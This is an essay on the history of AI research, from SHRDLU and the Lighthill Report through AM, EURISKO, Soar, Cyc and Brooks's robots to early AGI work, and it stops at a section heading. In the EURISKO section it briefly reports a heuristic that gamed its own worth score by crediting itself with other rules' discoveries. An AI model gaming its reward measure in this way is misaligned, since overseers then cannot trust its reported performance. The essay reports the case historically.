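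Winograd stored each action as a procedure that could call other procedures. If the hand is holding block B2 when the program is told to grasp block B1, the grasping procedure checks that B1 is movable, finds that the hand is full, and calls a procedure to get rid of B2. That procedure calls one to put B2 on the table, which finds an empty spot and calls another to put B2 there. This last procedure moves the hand. The program now has a stack of five unfinished goals.

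The program used the same stack to answer questions about its actions. When asked why it had put B2 on the table, it looked one level up the stack and replied that it did so to get rid of B2. When asked why it had got rid of B2, it looked up one more level and replied that it did so to grasp B1. The General Problem Solver had also worked through subgoals, but it chose them by comparing states, whereas Winograd wrote the sequence into each procedure.

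### What made the blocks world easy

Winograd chose such a small world so that he could give the program thorough knowledge of it. The scene contained five blocks, three pyramids and a box, and the list of facts about their positions was complete. Step 3 above worked because any blue pyramid on a block would have been in the list. In a real kitchen, if somebody doesn't remember an object being there, it is usually only because they haven't noticed it.

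Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, calls the blocks world logically closed and contrasts it with ordinary language. People who hear "the soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall" know at once that the women fell, because people tend to fall when shot. SHRDLU's strict deductions could not accommodate generalisations with exceptions, such as this one.

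SHRDLU's vocabulary was also small, about 175 words. Its definition of "pick up" was a procedure for grasping an object and raising the simulated hand. Wilks points out that this doesn't help with "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train". He doubted that the program's rules could cope if "block" could also mean an obstruction or a mental inhibition. A programmer could write a procedure for each extra meaning, but the program would then need a way to choose between them, which it had rarely needed in the blocks world.

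Winograd himself gave an even better example of the difficulty, in which somebody says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" refers to the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, but to the bottle if they have just asked for the furniture polish. To tell which, a listener has to know what tools and polish are for and guess what the speaker plans to do. Winograd wrote that SHRDLU's rules "touch only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

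He also warned that a program's output can be deceptive, because its author may have picked a problem that a special-purpose trick can solve. He considered two earlier language programs, ELIZA and STUDENT, examples of this, and said his own dialogue didn't rely on specially included patterns. That seems fair of the grammar, but the dialogue wasn't a held-out test. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd recalled that he had worked through the dialogue line by line. A question outside it had some chance of getting an answer if it was close enough to one of the originals. He said nobody had tried to make the program usable by a stranger, because the pressure was to have something to demonstrate.

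The transcript could easily persuade a reader who didn't know this. A later forum essay, *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, argues that the resulting optimism was completely wrong but not naive, given what people saw.

Wilks reports that by the end of 1974 Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU, begun a new system on entirely different principles, and called the old one "first generation" in a lecture. In a 1986 book with Fernando Flores, Winograd argued that programs of this kind don't understand language at all. Wilks thought the earlier change owed too much to fashion, since nobody had shown in print that the approach was fundamentally wrong. William Woods had built a system of essentially equivalent design that answered questions about Moon rocks, and Wilks considered it one of the most robust in use. The method therefore worked in a second small, closed world,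 but not in open conversation. The language models that eventually handled open conversation learned from huge amounts of text instead of relying on hand-written procedures.

### Lighthill's argument from combinatorial growth

SHRDLU was also the hardest case for the field's most influential critic, Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months on it. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

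Lighthill's main general explanation for the field's disappointments was the "combinatorial explosion". If a plan has r steps with n options at each, there are nʳ possible sequences. The table assumes a machine that checks a million sequences a second.

| Steps | Sequences with 10 options a step | Time to check | Sequences with 2 options a step | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 32 | almost none |
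| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ years | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |

Lighthill expected little from better hardware because, with ten options at each step, a machine a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

The columns for two options show what happens if a rule of thumb rejects eight of the ten options at every step. Lighthill accepted that such heuristics worked, but people who knew the subject well had to supply them. In chess programs, for example, the formula that scored each position used human players' knowledge, and the machine added speed and reliability. He concluded that programs did well in narrow areas where their programmers had put in a lot of detailed knowledge, and that the record of general-purpose programs was "wholly discouraging".

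Some researchers told Lighthill that SHRDLU had revived their optimism. He admired the thesis but thought it supported his case, because a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table top. The number of possible matches grows quickly with the size of the scene. A phrase that relates three different objects can match SHRDLU's eight blocks and pyramids in at most 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways, but in a warehouse of 1,000 objects it can match in nearly a billion. SHRDLU avoided checking every combination by discarding anything that wasn't, say, a red cube before it looked for a pyramid on top, but such shortcuts get harder to find as the descriptions get vaguer.

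Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and studied heuristics because of it. He argued that working out how to express and combine heuristics was a scientific problem, whoever supplied them. He called Lighthill's doubts about large stores of knowledge almost an act of faith, since nobody could yet know how much good heuristics could achieve. But he conceded that there was no solution in sight for making a program create its own heuristics.

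Donald Michie, who founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill hadn't consulted the leading American researchers. McCarthy adds in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's survey refers to many authors but to no specific papers. Michie compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. The comparison is good but exposes a weakness, because Michie admitted that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was still primitive.

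Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely sided with Lighthill. He said that AI researchers were taking credit for ideas from elsewhere, and that he had come across the idea of mixing grammar with meaning sixteen years earlier, in work on machine translation. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh defended AI as a way to state theories of the mind precisely. He wrote that when a theory is written as a program, its defects show up as soon as somebody runs it.

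Sutherland was right that the formula doesn't limit how good heuristics can be. Lighthill was right about what the programs had shown so far, and right that it was unrealistic to expect general systems with large stores of knowledge in the twentieth century. But he also called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", and by the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Those networks learned from examples and didn't have to search through combinations of rules written by people. His argument was strong against the methods he had surveyed but much weaker as a forecast about other methods. It still badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

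### McDermott's renaming test

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised mistakes in his own field and admitted to making them himself. One was the use of what he called wishful mnemonics, where programmers name a part of a program after the ability they hope it will have. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anybody still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. He objected to the name "General Problem Solver" for similar reasons. Mitchell later included the lure of such names among her fallacies about AI, as *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

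SHRDLU is a good program to try this on because Winograd replaced some of its original symbols with more readable names, as he notes in footnotes to his chapter. The table does the reverse, replacing readable names with less readable symbols.

| Name in the chapter | Neutral name | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | R1 | Records a link between two objects, checks it before moving them, and uses it to answer questions |
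| ANIMATE | T1 | Marks the words that can be the subject of "pick up" |
| Owning | R2 | Stores a link after the person types "the blue pyramid is mine", and uses it to answer questions |
| Motives | G7 | Describes the goal one level up the stack |

"Support" keeps much of its meaning when it is renamed R1. The R1 link must still disappear before the hand can pick up the lower block, and that is most of what support means in this world. "Animate" loses most of its meaning when it becomes T1. The program answered no when the person asked whether the table could pick up blocks, but T1 is only a mark on some words and has nothing to do with being alive.

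Of the concepts in Winograd's program, ownership was the least developed. After the user said that the blue pyramid was theirs, the program printed "I UNDERSTAND", and it could later work out which of the user's things were in the box. But none of the actions Winograd describes depended on who owned an object or changed its owner, so the program could not lend, steal or give back a pyramid.

"Motives" is harder to judge. Winograd commented that by keeping part of the goal stack, the system had "some understanding of its own motives". G7 only looks up a stored goal, but its answers are correct because that goal did cause the action. The test therefore shows which of the chapter's words describe something the program did and which ones readers had to fill in from their own knowledge, but it doesn't give a single answer on whether SHRDLU understood English.

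McDermott's other complaint was about papers that describe a program nobody has built. A researcher finishes a first version, lists its shortcomings, and explains how a second version will overcome them. The researcher then behaves as if describing the second version were the same as writing it. This discourages further research, because the problem looks solved and nobody else would get credit for solving it. He ended by hoping that people in other fields were just as bad, though he acknowledged that most AI researchers were responsible and produced good work.

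### How AM went from sets to prime numbers

Lenat built a second version of his program. The first, AM, started with about 115 concepts, such as sets, lists, equality and ways of combining operations, but no concept of number. Each concept was a record with slots for properties such as its definition, examples, generalisations and interest, and most of the slots were empty at first. Lenat also gave AM 243 heuristics. He later described such rules as "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*, and AM's rules contained much of his own hindsight about how mathematicians work.

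AM kept an agenda, which was a list of tasks such as "find examples of equal lists". Each task had a priority based on the reasons for doing it. The program repeated a simple cycle:

1. It took the task with the highest priority.
2. It collected the heuristics that applied to the concept in question or to more general concepts.
3. It ran them. They could fill in a slot, define a new concept or add tasks to the agenda.
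4. When even the best remaining task had a low priority, it ran a set of rules for suggesting new ones.

AM found that randomly chosen lists are hardly ever equal. One of its heuristics was to relax a definition that is so rarely satisfied, and this produced the concept of two lists having the same length. Another was to find a standard representative for things that count as the same. A list containing only copies of one symbol can represent every list of that length, and such lists behave like the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Joining two of them is addition, and further combinations gave multiplication and then divisors.

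A heuristic for examining extreme cases led AM to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, which is a standard theorem, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. AM could not prove anything, and Lenat could name its concepts and direct its attention during a run.

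Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but the automated mathematicians never came. AM stopped finding much of interest after its early successes with numbers.

### What EURISKO won

In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributes AM's eventual failure to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the areas it had opened up. Its rules were about sets and operations in general, but it needed rules about numbers. Sutherland had seen no solution to this problem. The EURISKO program stored heuristics as concepts with their own slots, so it could modify and test them like everything else.

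EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players designed fleets of warships within a fixed budget. Lenat gave the program the rules, and it spent many nights simulating battles and modifying its designs. In 1981 its fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships, deployed as a swarm, beat human players who had mostly built a few large, fast ones. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but EURISKO won again. They then told Lenat that they would end the tournament if it won a third time, and he stopped entering.

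EURISKO's wins were better evidence than SHRDLU's dialogue because other people wrote the rules, strangers designed the opposing fleets, and the second win came after a rule change that Lenat didn't control. But Lenat regularly went through EURISKO's results and weeded out the bad ideas. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. Measuring their separate contributions would have required one fleet designed by Lenat without the program and another by the program without Lenat.

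EURISKO's scores could also be misleading. One of its new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Eliezer Yudkowsky later complained that other researchers never reused EURISKO's ideas.

### What Ritchie and Hanna found in the published account

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, Lenat's first program, as a case study of a wider problem. They argued that much AI research consisted of large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content nobody had clearly stated, which left other researchers with nothing solid to build on. They compared the neat description of AM in Lenat's thesis with the detailed list of heuristics in its appendix and found that the two differed in many places.

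Lenat answered them point by point. He confirmed several of their guesses about how the program really worked:

- The rules for suggesting new tasks ended up in one long list, separate from the concepts.
- The rules for judging interest weren't stored where they should have been, although he agreed that this would have been easy to fix.
- He had left out some of the rules' opening conditions in the appendix to avoid repetition.
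- The 243 heuristics corresponded to about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large.

He insisted that the control cycle worked as he had reported and that the complications lay in the rules. He also said he strongly agreed with his critics' moral and wished they had chosen somebody else's program.

Most of these discrepancies are small. A more serious one concerned some obscure low-level rules that the thesis hardly explained. These rules generated and tested tiny programs in Lisp, the programming language Lenat had used to build AM, and he replied that they were central to how and why AM worked. Anyone who rebuilt AM from the account of concepts, agenda and heuristics alone would therefore have left out the rules it most depended on.

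### Why the programs appeared to work

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, developed this into a general explanation. AM represented each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. It found new concepts largely by making small changes to these programs. The step from equality to length shows how well this could work. In words, the definition of equal lists says:

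- If either input is empty or a single symbol, check whether the two inputs are identical.
- Otherwise, check that the first elements are equal, and check that the rests of the lists are equal.

Deleting the check on the first elements leaves a program that tests whether two lists have the same length. To compare (a, b, c) with (x, y, z), the program compares (b, c) with (y, z), then (c) with (z), and then two empty lists, which are identical, so the answer is yes. If it starts with (a, b) and (x, y, z), it ends up comparing an empty list with (z), so the answer is no. Deleting the other check instead leaves a program that tests whether two lists begin with the same element. Both possible deletions produce a meaningful concept, and the first leads to the natural numbers.

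Lisp has close ties to the mathematics of functions and lists, so basic mathematical concepts have very short definitions in it. A random change to a short definition has a good chance of producing another sensible concept. Lenat and Brown concluded that AM had benefited by accident from this fit between Lisp and mathematics.

The same method of making small changes to Lisp code worked poorly on heuristics. For example, the rule "if examples of a concept are rare, relax its definition" relaxes every definition if its condition is deleted, and makes rare concepts even rarer if "relax" is replaced with "tighten". Heuristics in Lisp were also much longer than definitions of list operations, and changing them almost always produced something useless. Lenat therefore designed a new language for EURISKO that split each heuristic into dozens of small slots, so that small changes would again tend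 to make sense.

Longuet-Higgins had expected a programmed theory to reveal its defects as soon as it ran. AM ran well for reasons its author had not fully understood, and these became clear only in the attempt to extend it. The theory was that heuristics can guide discovery. AM's results supported it much less than they seemed to, because a well-chosen notation accounted for a large share of the program's success. Rewriting AM's concepts in a less convenient language and running the same heuristics on them would have tested the theory directly.

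Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because researchers hadn't done the follow-up studies needed to find out what caused its successes and failures, though it had shown interesting new behaviour. Haase gives Lenat more credit, since most AI projects of the time got brief attention and a handful of examples, and nobody went back to explain them. Haase rebuilt EURISKO at MIT as a program called Cyrano, which also got from operations on sets to numbers, so the discovery didn't depend on the peculiarities of Lenat's code. Lenat came to believe that programs like his lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand.

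## The dispute between formal theorists and program builders, 1973 to 1999

Cyc was a large bet on one side of an argument already about ten years old. In the mid-1970s Roger Schank, who wrote programs for understanding stories, began sorting AI researchers into "neats" and "scruffies". Neats wanted to build intelligence on one formal method, usually logic, whose properties they could prove. Scruffies combined whatever methods seemed to help, then tested and adjusted the program until it did what they wanted. Schank considered himself a scruffy.

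The neats' best argument was that a proof covers cases nobody has tried. If a program's rules of inference never lead from true statements to a false one, that holds for ten million facts as well as for ten. A hand-tuned program has no such guarantee, and any addition may break it. The scruffies replied that intelligence involves many nearly unrelated problems, so there is no reason to expect one method to solve them all. In his 1983 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Nils Nilsson said the field needed both approaches. He thought programs could and should store much of their knowledge in a logic-like form, and that most of the untidy parts came from the subject matter.

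The labels conflated the question of whether to trust proofs or running programs with the question of whether intelligence depends on one mechanism or many. Neither Newell nor Simon wanted to replace programs with proofs, though people often listed them with the neats. Simon (1993) complained that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* was drifting from articles about programs to ones that proved theorems about intelligence. He argued that most knowledge of machine intelligence had come from building programs and examining how they performed, and that AI had no "Three Laws of Motion". Newell agreed about running programs, but he wanted a single architecture to underlie them.

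### Marr's two types of theory

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, thought the answer to the second question depended on the problem. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separated what a system computes, and why, from the steps it uses to compute it. The Fourier transform, for example, breaks a signal into its frequencies, and its mathematical definition is the same whether a computer or a set of lenses calculates it. Marr called a compact account of this kind a Type 1 theory.

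Some problems may have no simple theory, and Marr suggested predicting how a protein folds as a possible example. Many forces act on the chain of amino acids, but only a few matter at any moment, and which ones matter keeps changing. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. The shortest adequate description may then be the whole set of interacting processes, and Marr called this kind of description a Type 2 theory.

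Researchers who fail to find a compact theory of a problem can't be sure that none exists. A large program that solves the problem can even make the theory harder to find, because the decisions that matter are mixed in with hundreds of minor ones. Something like this happened with AM, whose success depended on a fit between Lisp and mathematics that Lenat recognised only later.

Neat theories can also mislead. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics. He then found textures that differed in those statistics and still looked the same. Marr explained texture discrimination with a messier collection of processes, and he suspected that English grammar might also be Type 2.

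He therefore concluded that a compact theory can be valuable before anyone has a good program for it, but a big collection of processes "is interesting only if" it works. By that standard, he judged SHRDLU and several other famous programs either too simple to be interesting theories or too complex for how poorly they performed. He still thought such exploratory programs had been a necessary stage.

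Marr's protein example has held up well. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most test proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, and there is still no short theory that does the same. But Marr expected people to work out the many processes one by one, and AlphaFold 2 instead learned its millions of numerical settings from known proteins.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

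A year before Marr's essay, Newell and Simon published a much broader claim in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the text of their 1975 lecture for the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, change and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning that the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process, which the machine can then carry out.

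Their hypothesis was that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined the terms carefully:

- *Necessary* means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.
- *Sufficient* means that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised so as to show general intelligence.
- *General intelligent action* means behaviour with the same scope as human action, suited to the system's goals and to the situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

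Newell and Simon wrote that there is no "intelligence principle", just as there is no "vital principle" that makes things alive. They compared their physical symbol system hypothesis to the theory that living things are made of cells, which shows biologists what to look for but leaves nearly all the details open. They proposed a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, to supply some of the details.

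Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that manipulating symbols is both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence. As evidence that it is sufficient, they cited the scores of programs that had shown some intelligence in puzzles, games, language and vision. Their evidence that it is necessary came from psychology, where programs that manipulated symbols had become the leading models of how people solve problems and form concepts. They also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to show how it could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

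The programs were weak evidence for sufficiency, since each one handled a narrow area and the claim was about general intelligence. The definition also makes sufficiency easy to satisfy. General-purpose computers are physical symbol systems, so a neural network running on one counts in favour of the hypothesis, even if nothing inside the network resembles the lists and rules Newell and Simon had in mind. Necessity was the riskier claim. People are the main example of general intelligence, and a model that matches some of their behaviour doesn't show that their brains work by manipulating symbols. The negative argument, like the one for the Logic Theorist, would lose its force once somebody built a good alternative.

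### Newell's case for one theory

Newell worried that psychology's results weren't adding up to anything. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972), a commentary published in 1973, he praised the experiments presented at a symposium and then asked where hundreds more like them would lead. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as people's better memory for the last items on a list, and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind works on one thing at a time or several at once. He doubted that thirty more years of this work, with another hundred phenomena and forty more questions, would produce a science of the mind. Questions rarely got settled. For example, one effect in listening had led to hundreds of papers over 18 years, and a new explanation had just come out.

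Newell blamed this partly on people using different methods for the same task. Suppose ten people each learn a fact in a single moment, one on the first trial, another on the second, and so on. Their average score rises by ten percentage points a trial, which looks like gradual learning even though each person learned all at once. His rules for experimenters were to find out which method each person is using and never to average over different methods.

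That requires knowing which methods are possible, which the theories of the time did not specify. They described separate parts, such as a short-term memory, but not the control structure that determines what happens next. Newell compared this to knowing that a programming language can add and take logarithms, but not how it orders those operations. Without a specified control structure, a theorist could invent a new sequence of steps for every experiment.

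Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write complete programs that do the experimental task, study everything involved in one complex activity such as chess, or build a single program that reads the instructions for many different experiments and carries them out. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he called for theories that cover problem solving, memory, learning, perception, language and more with a single set of mechanisms, and used a program called Soar as his example. According to Simon's National Academy of Sciences memoir of him, Newell had come to believe that psychologists already had enough data to work out much of the mind's architecture.

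### How Soar makes a decision

Before Soar, Newell worked on MERLIN, a system that used analogy for everything, matching its stored knowledge against whatever it was given to interpret. Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell's partners on Soar, report in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) that MERLIN never worked well enough to be useful. Soar began in 1982 and stored its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. Rules helped with a problem Newell had met in the General Problem Solver, which could go down a long chain of subgoals with no way for the top level to regain control.

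*NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates Soar's cycle with the water-jug problem, one of the tasks the General Problem Solver had handled. Suppose the goal is to get exactly one litre into a three-litre jug, using a five-litre jug and a tap.

1. *Input*: Soar puts the current state into its working memory, a temporary store. Both jugs are empty.
2. *Propose*: Soar compares its rules with this state. One matching rule proposes filling the large jug, and another proposes filling the small one.
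3. *Select*: Soar looks for knowledge that favours either move. It finds none, so there is a tie, which is one kind of impasse.
4. *Subgoal*: Soar automatically sets up the subgoal of breaking the tie and runs the same cycle on an imagined copy of the jugs. It finds a solution in four moves that starts with the small jug: fill it, pour it into the large jug, fill it again, and top up the large jug, which leaves one litre. Any solution that starts with the large jug takes at least six moves.
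5. *Return*: the subgoal sends back a preference for filling the small jug, which breaks the tie.
6. *Apply and output*: Soar makes the move, and a new cycle begins.

If Soar gets stuck inside the subgoal, it creates another subgoal there. Impasses also arise when no rule proposes a move or when preferences conflict, as *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes.

Soar then learns from the impasse by chunking. It traces which facts about the original situation the answer depended on, and writes a new rule with those facts as its conditions. The rule would be roughly "if both jugs are empty, they hold five and three litres, and the goal is one litre in the small jug, prefer to fill the small jug". The next time Soar faces this situation, no tie occurs. The rule omits the colour of the jugs, which played no part in the reasoning, but includes their sizes, so it doesn't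 apply to jugs of seven and four litres.

Chunking had some support from psychology. Newell and Rosenbloom found that improvement with practice follows a similar curve across a wide range of tasks, and chunking can produce curves of this shape. The time a task takes is roughly B × N⁻ᵃ, where N is the number of times the person has done it, and B and a are constants. If a is 0.3, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19%, whether from 10 attempts to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

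### How general Soar was

Soar's builders tested it on an unusually varied set of tasks. Their colleague John McDermott teased them into rebuilding part of R1, an expert system for configuring computers. The new version could reason slowly from general knowledge about the task, then use chunking to turn the results into fast, specific rules. Laird and Rosenbloom list thirteen named Soar systems, for tasks including logic puzzles, language, algorithm design and railway switching. One system learned more than 10,000 rules without slowing down.

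This is good evidence that one control structure can serve many tasks. But these were thirteen separate systems, and people still had to supply the knowledge for each one, as they had for the General Problem Solver. Soar also had little ability to interact with the outside world when Newell chose it as his example, and Laird and Rosenbloom call it "in many ways a weak vessel". Newell presented it only as a candidate. He expected many unified theories on the way to a correct one, and compared them to high jumpers who have to clear a rising bar just to qualify.

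Until about 2004, Soar mostly kept to one mechanism for each function. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* sets out two of Soar's early assumptions: that one memory holds skills, facts and personal experiences, and that all long-term learning happens by chunking. The developers then added separate memories for facts and for past events, a system for mental imagery, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts preferences according to reward. According to *Xapagy* (2011), the event memory stores snapshots of working memory in the order they occurred.

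Chunking was an awkward way for Soar to learn simple facts. If somebody tells Soar that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and Soar reasons from that statement and chunks the result, the statement becomes a condition of the new rule. The rule then recalls Canberra only when somebody has just mentioned it. Soar's developers found cumbersome ways around this, whereas a separate memory can simply store the fact.

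The change is evidence against the claim that a single memory and a single way of learning are enough in practice, but not against the idea of a unified architecture, because the same decision cycle still connects the parts. It also made Soar harder to test as a theory. With several ways to learn, a builder can often find one that produces the right behaviour, so success on a task is weaker evidence for any of them. *CogRec* (2025) connected Soar to a language model that suggests an answer when Soar's own rules don't provide one, and chunking saves the answer as a rule. The language model supplies some of the knowledge that people used to write, but much of the system's generality then comes from that model.

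### Simon's preference for smaller theories

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon departed from Newell and favoured "models of middle range", each covering one kind of activity, such as learning word lists or understanding physics problems. He thought complex systems could usually be studied in parts and at separate levels. Biologists, for example, had worked out the laws of heredity long before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He pointed out that even physics consists largely of theories about particular phenomena, loosely tied together by a few broad ones.

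One of his examples is a formula for the longest list of words a person can repeat back immediately. People can keep about two seconds' worth of material in mind. It takes about 300 milliseconds to retrieve each familiar word and 80 to say each syllable, so 300C + 80S = 2,000, where C is the number of words and S the number of syllables. The formula predicts a limit of about 5.3 one-syllable words or 3.7 three-syllable ones. It is easy to test but does not explain how people play chess.

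Simon wasn't against Soar, but he suggested that Newell's goal was better described as unified theories of the *control* of cognition, since each ability would still need explaining even if all of them used one decision cycle. He also proposed comparing large and small theories by dividing the number of observations a theory explains by the number of features its author could adjust. A broad theory can score well only if the number of observations it explains grows faster than the number of adjustable features. This ratio was hard to calculate for programs because there was no agreed way to count their adjustable features.

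### Minsky's society of mind

Minsky went further than Simon and rejected the search for a central mechanism. In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he described the mind as a large number of simple processes, called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. An agent for building towers, for instance, activates other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it down. He wrote that the power of intelligence comes from diversity, "not from any single, perfect principle".

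Minsky used the theory to explain a well-known experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. Young children who watch water being poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one usually say that there is now more water. Older children say the amount is the same. Minsky proposed that a young child's judgement follows the agent for height, while an older child has a new agent that manages several appearance agents. The water looks taller but also thinner, so the appearance agents cancel each other out, and the answer comes from an agent that records that no water was added.

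That is a plausible account of how a new layer of organisation could change a child's mind without changing the older parts. But Minsky didn't turn the whole book into a program, and under its theory he could add another agent whenever a result didn't fit. Soar's developers built a running model of a related change, in which children learn that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. The model was much narrower, but other people could run it and see where it failed.

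### What became of Cyc

Lenat started Cyc because expert systems were brittle. He often pointed out that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles, since it had no information about cars or people beyond what affected the diagnosis. He also argued that learning depends on what the learner already knows. He expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn most of the rest by reading, and he hoped to reach that point in the mid-1990s.

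Cyc was scruffy in spirit, although its staff wrote its knowledge in a formal language based on logic, the kind neats favored. They added whatever facts, categories and special-purpose reasoning methods seemed necessary. They also had to divide the knowledge into separate contexts, because a statement can be true in a vampire story and false in a medical textbook.

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, went to see Cyc. In one demonstration, a request for a picture of someone relaxing brought up a photograph of men in beachwear with surfboards. The caption didn't mention relaxing, so Cyc had to connect it with what the caption did describe. Pratt had also brought a long list of everyday questions, most of which were far beyond Cyc's abilities. His list was a better test than the demonstration because Cyc's staff hadn't chosen the questions.

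The project continued after Lenat's death in 2023. By then its staff had spent well over a thousand person-years entering tens of millions of facts and rules, and organisations such as the Cleveland Clinic had used it for specialised searches. But it never reached the stage where it could learn mainly by reading. Lenat was right that machines would need a great deal of ordinary knowledge, though language models later got much of it from text that people had written for other purposes. This doesn't prove that hand-entered knowledge could never have worked, but forty years was ample time to test the approach.

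### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought Cyc and Soar were both wrong to start with abstract reasoning instead of sensing and acting. Earlier robots such as Shakey, built in California in the late 1960s, used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned with the model, and then acted. This was slow, and the plan could fail if anything moved. From the mid-1980s, Brooks built robots with no central model. He argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look at it again whenever it needs to.

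Brooks's design used layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. In an early robot, the bottom layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks finished and tested each layer before adding another. A higher layer could override some of the signals below it, but the lower layers kept running. If a person stepped in front of the robot as it headed for a doorway, it moved aside without having to revise a plan.

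Another robot, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, and the arm pulled back whenever the hand had closed on something. No part of the program signaled to the arm that a search for a can had succeeded, so Herbert also carried away a can if somebody put one in its hand.

Brooks's tests were harder than SHRDLU's in one important way, because they took place in real offices that nobody had simplified for the robot, but the tasks were much simpler. The philosopher David Kirsh objected that this approach suits activities in which the robot can sense everything it needs, whereas much of human thought concerns absent things, such as next week's appointments. In 1993 Brooks's group began building Cog, a humanoid robot, partly to find out how far the approach could go. It learned to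 reach for objects and follow faces with its eyes, but when the project ended about ten years later it was still far from human abilities.

The approach did much better in cheap, reliable machines. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, released the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The early models cleaned rooms using simple behaviours and no map. Later models added cameras and built a map of the house, so they could clean in straight rows and return to places they had missed.

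## How the first self-described AGI researchers argued about tests and theories, 1997 to 2012

The Roomba did one job well, like most of the successful AI systems of its time. A small group of researchers thought the field had abandoned its original goal, and they set out to build general intelligence directly. They soon disagreed about whether one principle could produce it and how to tell, halfway through a project, whether it was working.

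### From Webmind to a field with a name

Ben Goertzel, who had trained as a mathematician, co-founded the company Intelligenesis in New York in 1997. It later renamed itself after its main program, Webmind, in which many software agents were supposed to cooperate until general intelligence emerged. The company also worked on products for sorting documents and predicting financial markets. It ran out of money in 2001, after internet shares crashed. Webmind had shown no general intelligence by then, but that is weak evidence against the design because the company had not finished building it.

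Pei Wang had worked at Webmind, and so had Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, started a successor to Webmind called Novamente. They also edited a book of designs by various researchers and, at Legg's suggestion, called it *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) say in the preface that this kind of research had never had a name, although the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase ten years earlier.

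Goertzel and Pennachin's preface to the collection they edited opens with Marvin Minsky's complaint that AI had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". The two editors wanted systems that could learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were created. They distinguished this work from both narrow AI and pure theory that never gets as far as the details of a program. The contributors included Wang, who presented NARS, and Marcus Hutter, who defined an ideal agent mathematically, but none offered a complete solution. The editors had heard serious estimates for reaching the goal that ranged from five years to several centuries. Goertzel and others held a workshop near Washington in 2006 and the first full AGI conference in Memphis in 2008.

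### Yudkowsky's case against a single principle

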